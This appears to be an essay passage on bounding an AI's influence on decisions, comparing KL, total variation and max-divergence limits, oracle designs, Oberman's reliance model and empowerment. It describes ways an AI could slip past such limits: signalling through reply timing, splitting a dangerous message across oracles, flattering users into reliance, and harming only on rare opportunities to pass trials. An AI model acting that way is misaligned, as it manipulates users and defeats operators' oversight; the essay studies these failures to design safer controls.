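Armstrong and O'Rourke require every answer on the list to be safe, which is more than the argument needs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is. This is the idea behind quantilizers, AI systems that rank the options from a trusted source and pick at random from the best few per cent. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute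 (MIRI), introduces Jessica Taylor's work on them. She wanted to avoid an AI that pursues its stated goal as hard as it can, such as one that makes money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

Picking at random from the best 1/32 of the options makes no option more than 32 times as likely as before, so it provides the same guarantee as a list of 32 answers. The post *when to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that no other method achieves more of the stated goal under a given limit on how many times as likely any option can become.

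The guarantee also assumes that the AI can't convey anything through timing or refusals. An AI that can say "safe" or "unsafe" or refuse to answer has three options, so the list of possible answers should include a blank one, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's does. An AI that has two words and can also choose which second of a minute to reply in has 120 options, or 6.9 bits. Operators can remove this choice by releasing every answer after the same delay.

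Several answers together can be dangerous even if each is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a question with 1,024 possible answers and a designer who trusts messages of up to 5 bits. The designer might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking questions into parts that people can verify one at a time, and rewarding the AI only for its next answer, so it has no reason to plan across several answers.

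A long list weakens the guarantee for even a single answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong suggests asking which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle earns its reward if, a year later, people judge its choice to have done better than a project picked at random. But a choice among a million projects takes 20 bits, and if one of them would end in disaster, the oracle could choose it. One commenter worried that, given a list of plans written by people, the oracle might avoid recommending one that would stop a hostile AI from arising, because the hostile AI could then give it the maximum reward.

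### Total variation distance and max-divergence

A limit on the number of answers restricts how many times more likely an event can become. People could also limit the difference between two probabilities, or the KL divergence. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes in the baseline and P the distribution with the AI's answers. Then

total variation distance = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

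max-divergence = log₂ of the maximum, over all events A, of P(A)/Q(A).

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1. Max-divergence is measured in bits and is never smaller than the KL divergence, because KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of the ratios P(x)/Q(x) and max-divergence is the largest of those logarithms. With a list of N answers, the max-divergence from the random-answer baseline is at most log₂ N bits.

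Here are the three measures for the pharmacist's decision, relative to no answer, assuming she again withholds the drugs with probability equal to her belief that they are unsafe.

| | "unsafe" | "safe" | Overall, with each answer half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of withholding, before and after | 1/16, 15/16 | 1/16, 0 | 1/16, 15/32 |
| KL divergence | 3.42 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.93 bits |
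| Total variation distance | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Max-divergence | 3.91 bits | 0.09 bits | 2.91 bits |

The AI has only two answers, yet the overall max-divergence in the table is 2.91 bits. The 1-bit guarantee still holds, because it applies to a comparison with random answers and the 2.91 bits come from a comparison with no answer.

The three measures differ most for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a baseline probability q of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A KL limit of 1 bit allows any probability p for which

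p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 1.

For this q, the left side is very nearly 30p − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The left side reaches 1 when p is about 0.042, so the AI could make the disaster about 45 million times as likely without exceeding the limit.

| Baseline probability of the event | Highest probability under a KL limit of 1 bit | Under a total variation limit of 0.01 | Under a max-divergence limit of 1 bit |
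|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³⁰ | 4.2% | 1% | 2⁻²⁹ |
| 1% | 28% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 100% | 51% | 100% |

The KL limit is weak here because KL divergence is an average. The disaster becomes 2²⁵ times more probable, but that factor counts only in the 4% of cases in which the disaster happens. Even if the baseline were a billion times lower, at 2⁻⁶⁰, the limit would allow a 1.9% probability of disaster.

For everyday decisions, the total variation limit is the strictest of the three. A max-divergence limit of 1 bit lets an AI raise the probability of a choice from 50% to 100%, because it allows any probability to double.

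This matters when a disaster takes many steps. Suppose it happens only if 30 independent mishaps all occur, each with a probability of 1/2, and the AI gives one answer before each. With a max-divergence limit of 1 bit on each answer, the AI can make every mishap certain, and therefore the disaster. With a total variation limit of 0.01 on each answer, it can raise each mishap's probability to 51%, which makes the disaster only 1.8 times as likely. A max-divergence limit of 1 bit on the whole series would let the AI at most double the disaster's probability. Someone who wants to prevent rare disasters should therefore limit the whole series and not just each answer.

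Some researchers penalize KL divergence instead of setting a maximum. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) describes decision makers who weigh what they gain by departing from a reference distribution against a penalty for the departure. The paper is about decisions with limited resources, but the same rule could discourage an AI from moving far from a baseline. If the penalty is α units of utility per bit, the best compromise multiplies the baseline probability of each outcome x by 2^(U(x)/α), where U(x) is what the AI gains from x, and then rescales the results to sum to one. This does not protect against an AI with enough to gain. If the disaster has a baseline probability of 2⁻³⁰, and the AI gains 30α from it and nothing from anything else, the rule multiplies 2⁻³⁰ by 2³⁰, and after rescaling the AI brings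 about the disaster half the time.

A strict max-divergence limit blocks help along with harm. Suppose the safest treatment is to take the two drugs 12 hours apart, and the pharmacist would think of this on her own one time in a thousand. Under a limit of 1 bit, the AI can raise that to only two times in a thousand. If she would never have thought of it, the AI can't get her to adopt it at all. In that case, a total variation limit of 0.01 would let her adopt it at most one time in a hundred, which isn't much better.

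### Adding stakes

Suppose one answer raises the probability that an office worker has soup for lunch from 50% to 60%. Another raises the probability that a pharmacist hands over two drugs that are fatal together from 50% to 60%. The two shifts are equal by every measure above, with a KL divergence of 0.03 bits, a total variation distance of 0.1, and a max-divergence of 0.26 bits. A limit on consequences has to treat them differently, so it needs a harm function, which assigns a number to how bad each outcome is.

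If every outcome's harm is between zero and H, a total variation limit of 0.01 means expected harm can rise by at most 0.01 × H. That maximum is a hundredth of a death if the worst outcome is one death, but 10 million deaths if the worst outcome is a billion. A limit that seems strict for an AI used in a pharmacy could therefore be useless for one that advises a government.

A max-divergence limit of 1 bit ensures that expected harm at most doubles from the baseline, for every harm function that is never negative. People who disagree about what counts as harm can therefore agree on the guarantee, but they still need a harm function to decide whether twice the baseline harm is acceptable. The guarantee fails if benefits can offset harms. Suppose the baseline has one unit of each, for a net harm of zero. An AI could double the harm and remove the benefit, raising the net harm to two.

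The guardrail that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose limits the log-odds of harm. For a rare harm, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so a limit of 1 bit on the log-odds allows the probability to roughly double, much as max-divergence does. For a harm with a baseline probability of 50%, it allows a rise to 67%, whereas max-divergence allows 100%. The guardrail doesn't restrict harmless choices, such as what to have for lunch. However, someone has to specify beforehand which events are harmful and then predict them, and the guardrail doesn't cover harms that nobody specified.

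There is no neutral way to choose the harm function. Under the pharmacist's 5% rule, handing over an unsafe pair is 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one. Suppose a pair has a 3% chance of being unsafe and the AI persuades her to hand it over. On her weights, the expected harm is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57 for handing it over and 0.97 for withholding it, so the AI reduced the expected harm. A regulator who considers handing over an unsafe pair 50 times as bad as withholding a safe one would calculate an expected harm of 1.5 for handing it over and conclude that the AI increased the expected harm. A patient in severe pain might give more weight to the harm of withholding a safe pair than either of them does.

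### Oberman's model of reliance

People may follow an AI's advice more often as they get used to it. In a model published in August 2026, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, represents this with a single number ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the AI recommends with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

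P = (1 − ε) × default + ε × directed.

Subtracting the default from both sides shows how far the AI can move one round:

TV(P, default) = ε × TV(directed, default) ≤ ε.

The fraction of behaviour that follows the advice therefore also bounds the AI's influence in total variation distance. If the pharmacist follows the AI on 5% of questions, the AI can't change the probability of any event in the next round by more than 5 percentage points.

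Small changes in each round can still cost a lot over time. Suppose that each round is worth between 0 and 1 to the person, and that each counts for γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before. The most that all the rounds can be worth is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Oberman shows that a person who keeps following their own best plan in the other rounds loses at most

ε/(1 − γ)² = 0.05/0.01 = 5.

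One factor of 10 arises because a single piece of bad advice can spoil all the rounds that follow, and the other because the AI gets another chance to give bad advice in every round. A 5% influence could therefore make the person lose as much as half of everything they value.

Actual losses may be lower than that ceiling. Oberman also gives an example in which following one piece of bad advice leaves the person permanently in a worthless state. With the same figures, his formula for that case gives a loss of 3.1. If bad advice spoiled only the round in which the person followed it, the loss would be 0.5. Once ε reaches 0.1, the ceiling is 10 and rules out no possible loss.

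The main result of the model is that checking ε once, when the AI goes into use, doesn't limit the eventual loss. Oberman gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. In the model, an AI rewarded for approval can choose messages that build this kind of reliance:

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

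where η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. In his numerical example, reliance doesn't fade, and a flattering message costs the AI 0.1 units of approval now but converts 1% of the person's remaining independence into reliance. Reliant users also give higher approval. If each round counts 95% as much as the last, the AI does best to flatter for 64 rounds, by which time the user follows 47% of its advice. An inspector who measured ε on the first day would have found zero.

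Inspecting each message doesn't help either. No message can change behaviour by more than the current ε, so a rule that permits changes up to ε never blocks anything. A fixed threshold would also let through a flattering message that recommends exactly what the person already planned to do.

Oberman finds that two safeguards partly work. An outside cap on ε limits how much a person can lose in future, and regular memory resets can remove the AI's incentive to flatter. In the numerical example, flattery pays only if sessions last at least 16 rounds. Neither safeguard reverses harm that the AI has already done, and both also restrict good advice.

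The model leaves out a common response to advice, which is to learn something from it and then make one's own choice. For example, a driver might infer from a recommended detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The pharmacist who updates her beliefs and then decides for herself is closer to this driver than to someone who obeys 5% of the time, so her compliance rate would miss much of the AI's influence on her. Oberman acknowledges this omission. He also concedes that total variation distance doesn't distinguish a displacement with minor consequences from a catastrophic one of the same size, and that real people trust an AI to different degrees on different subjects.

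### Empowerment

Empowerment also measures influence in bits. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states of the world. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out that empowerment can't exceed T log₂ A bits for an agent that acts T times and chooses from A actions each time. An AI that answers ten questions with "safe" or "unsafe" therefore has an empowerment of at most 10 bits. If the effects of its actions are fully predictable, its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events it can bring about.

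Empowerment compares an AI's possible answers with one another, not with silence. Suppose a pharmacist would normally hand over a pair of drugs but withholds them if the AI says "unsafe" or "dangerous". An AI that can say only those two words has zero empowerment over her decision, although either word reverses it. Empowerment also doesn't reflect stakes, since control over one person's lunch and control over a ban at 1,000 pharmacies can both count as 1 bit.

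Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mainly study the power that people keep when they work with an AI. They show that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment may give them control over things they don't care about. For example, choosing among 1,000 background colours for a screen offers about 10 bits of influence, while choosing between the right drug and the wrong one offers 1 bit. In their simulations, empowerment and two measures that involve the person's goals were correlated, but they agreed on the best situation for the person only about half the time, as expected by chance.

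One of those other measures, which they take from Heitzig and Potham, starts from a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal g, C(g) is the probability that the person would attain it if they tried. Their individual power is

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable success counts for more than a gamble. Someone who could certainly attain any of four goals has a power of 2 bits. If an AI's advice halves each of those chances and ζ is 2, their power falls to log₂(4 × 1/4), or 0 bits.

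A bound on influence could limit this fall in power. It would detect a case that information measures miss, in which every choice leads to the result the person wanted from a different choice. An observer could still work out the person's goals from the results, so the mutual information between goals and results wouldn't change, but the person would achieve none of their goals. Oberman similarly rejects empowerment as a measure of loss because it has no connection to what people value. The drawback of including goals is that someone has to list them, and an AI could do great harm to an unlisted goal.

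### Choosing a baseline

Every limit on an AI's influence depends on what its answer is compared with, such as no answer, an answer from a trusted source, or a random answer. These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose that the pharmacist follows the 5% rule, that 15 pairs in 32 are unsafe, and that the trusted source is a handbook that is always right.

| What the AI does | Decisions that differ from no answer | From following the handbook | From following a coin toss |
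|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as reliably as she thinks | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| Always says "safe" | 100% | 47% | 50% |
| Always says "unsafe" | 0% | 53% | 50% |

An AI that always says "unsafe" has no influence compared with no answer, because she would have withheld every pair anyway. But compared with the handbook, it is the most influential of the three, because it leads her to withhold all the safe pairs that the handbook would have cleared.

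The natural baseline for measuring what an AI changed is what would have happened if it had given no answer. But a pharmacist without that AI might phone a colleague or ask a different AI. Her unassisted ability can also decline with disuse, as Oberman points out, though his model compares people with how they would have acted without the AI at the start. If she forgets over five years how to check for drug interactions, an operator who uses her current ability as the baseline will find that the AI has become more useful, while one who uses her original ability will find that she has lost a skill.

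A trusted answer is the better baseline for someone who wants the AI to be influential when it is right. Under a limit measured from the handbook, the reliable AI could reverse half of her decisions and still stay within 3%. But a trusted source can be hard to find. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where trusted distributions come from and who picks the acceptable level of risk. It cautions that loosening the limit can seem to improve results until the system fails, possibly without warning. People also tend to ask an AI questions that have no trusted answer. An operator could pay experts to answer a sample of questions, but this works only for questions that experts can answer.

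A random answer is the easiest baseline to calculate, since it requires only the list of possible answers. It is also a strange standard for advice, because nobody would run a pharmacy by answering at random. In the table, it doesn't distinguish between the three AIs. Designers also can't improve the guarantee by adding harmless answers. If one answer in 32 is deadly, a random draw is deadly with probability 1/32, and the limit on the risk from the worst choice is 32 × 1/32 = 1. Adding 992 harmless answers lowers the random risk to 1/1,024 but raises the factor to 1,024, so the limit is still 1.

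### Withholding answers at random

An operator can estimate the no-answer baseline by withholding some answers at random and comparing the outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, already withholds answers this way, but to prevent manipulation. It is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it cannot earn more by manipulating its readers. In their simulation of company profits, a public prediction raised one company's profit from 6 to 7.8, which this comparison would count as an influence of 1.8. A drawback of the design is that the oracle learned to predict profits in the world where nobody sees its predictions, so its public predictions stayed wrong.

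In the pharmacy, the operator might withhold 100 of 1,000 answers. Under the 5% rule, the pharmacist would hand over none of those 100 pairs and about 450 of the other 900. The operator would estimate that the AI raises the handover rate by 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

She has to know that the silences are random, or she might take a missing answer as a warning. She might also remember the AI's answer about the same pair from the day before, and the comparison would then understate the AI's influence. To measure slower effects, such as growing reliance, an operator would have to assign whole pharmacies to work with or without the AI for months.

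The more serious objection is that such comparisons measure averages. Suppose that, over 100,000 questions, an AI's warnings prevent ten deaths and its false reassurances cause four. The comparison would show six fewer deaths, which is true and may be a good reason to use the AI, but it would hide the four deaths the reassurances caused. The operator could look for them by analysing each type of drug or patient separately, but would need to know which types to separate.

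Rare disasters are even harder to detect. An operator would need roughly 24 million cases where the AI answers and 24 million where it stays silent to have a good chance of noticing that it has doubled a one-in-a-million risk. For a risk of 2⁻³⁰, the operator would need about 25 billion of each. An AI that gave harmful advice only when it had an unusual opportunity could therefore pass a very large trial.

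*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests checking a random selection of answers after the AI has given them, so that it can't know which ones people will check. The paper says that exhaustively testing a thousand answers would give a pretty good estimate of an AI's trustworthiness, however many questions people asked. This is right about the rate of errors, which is probably below 0.3% if all thousand answers pass. But that could still mean up to 30,000 bad answers in 10 million, and the test doesn't measure how much harm the worst of them would do.
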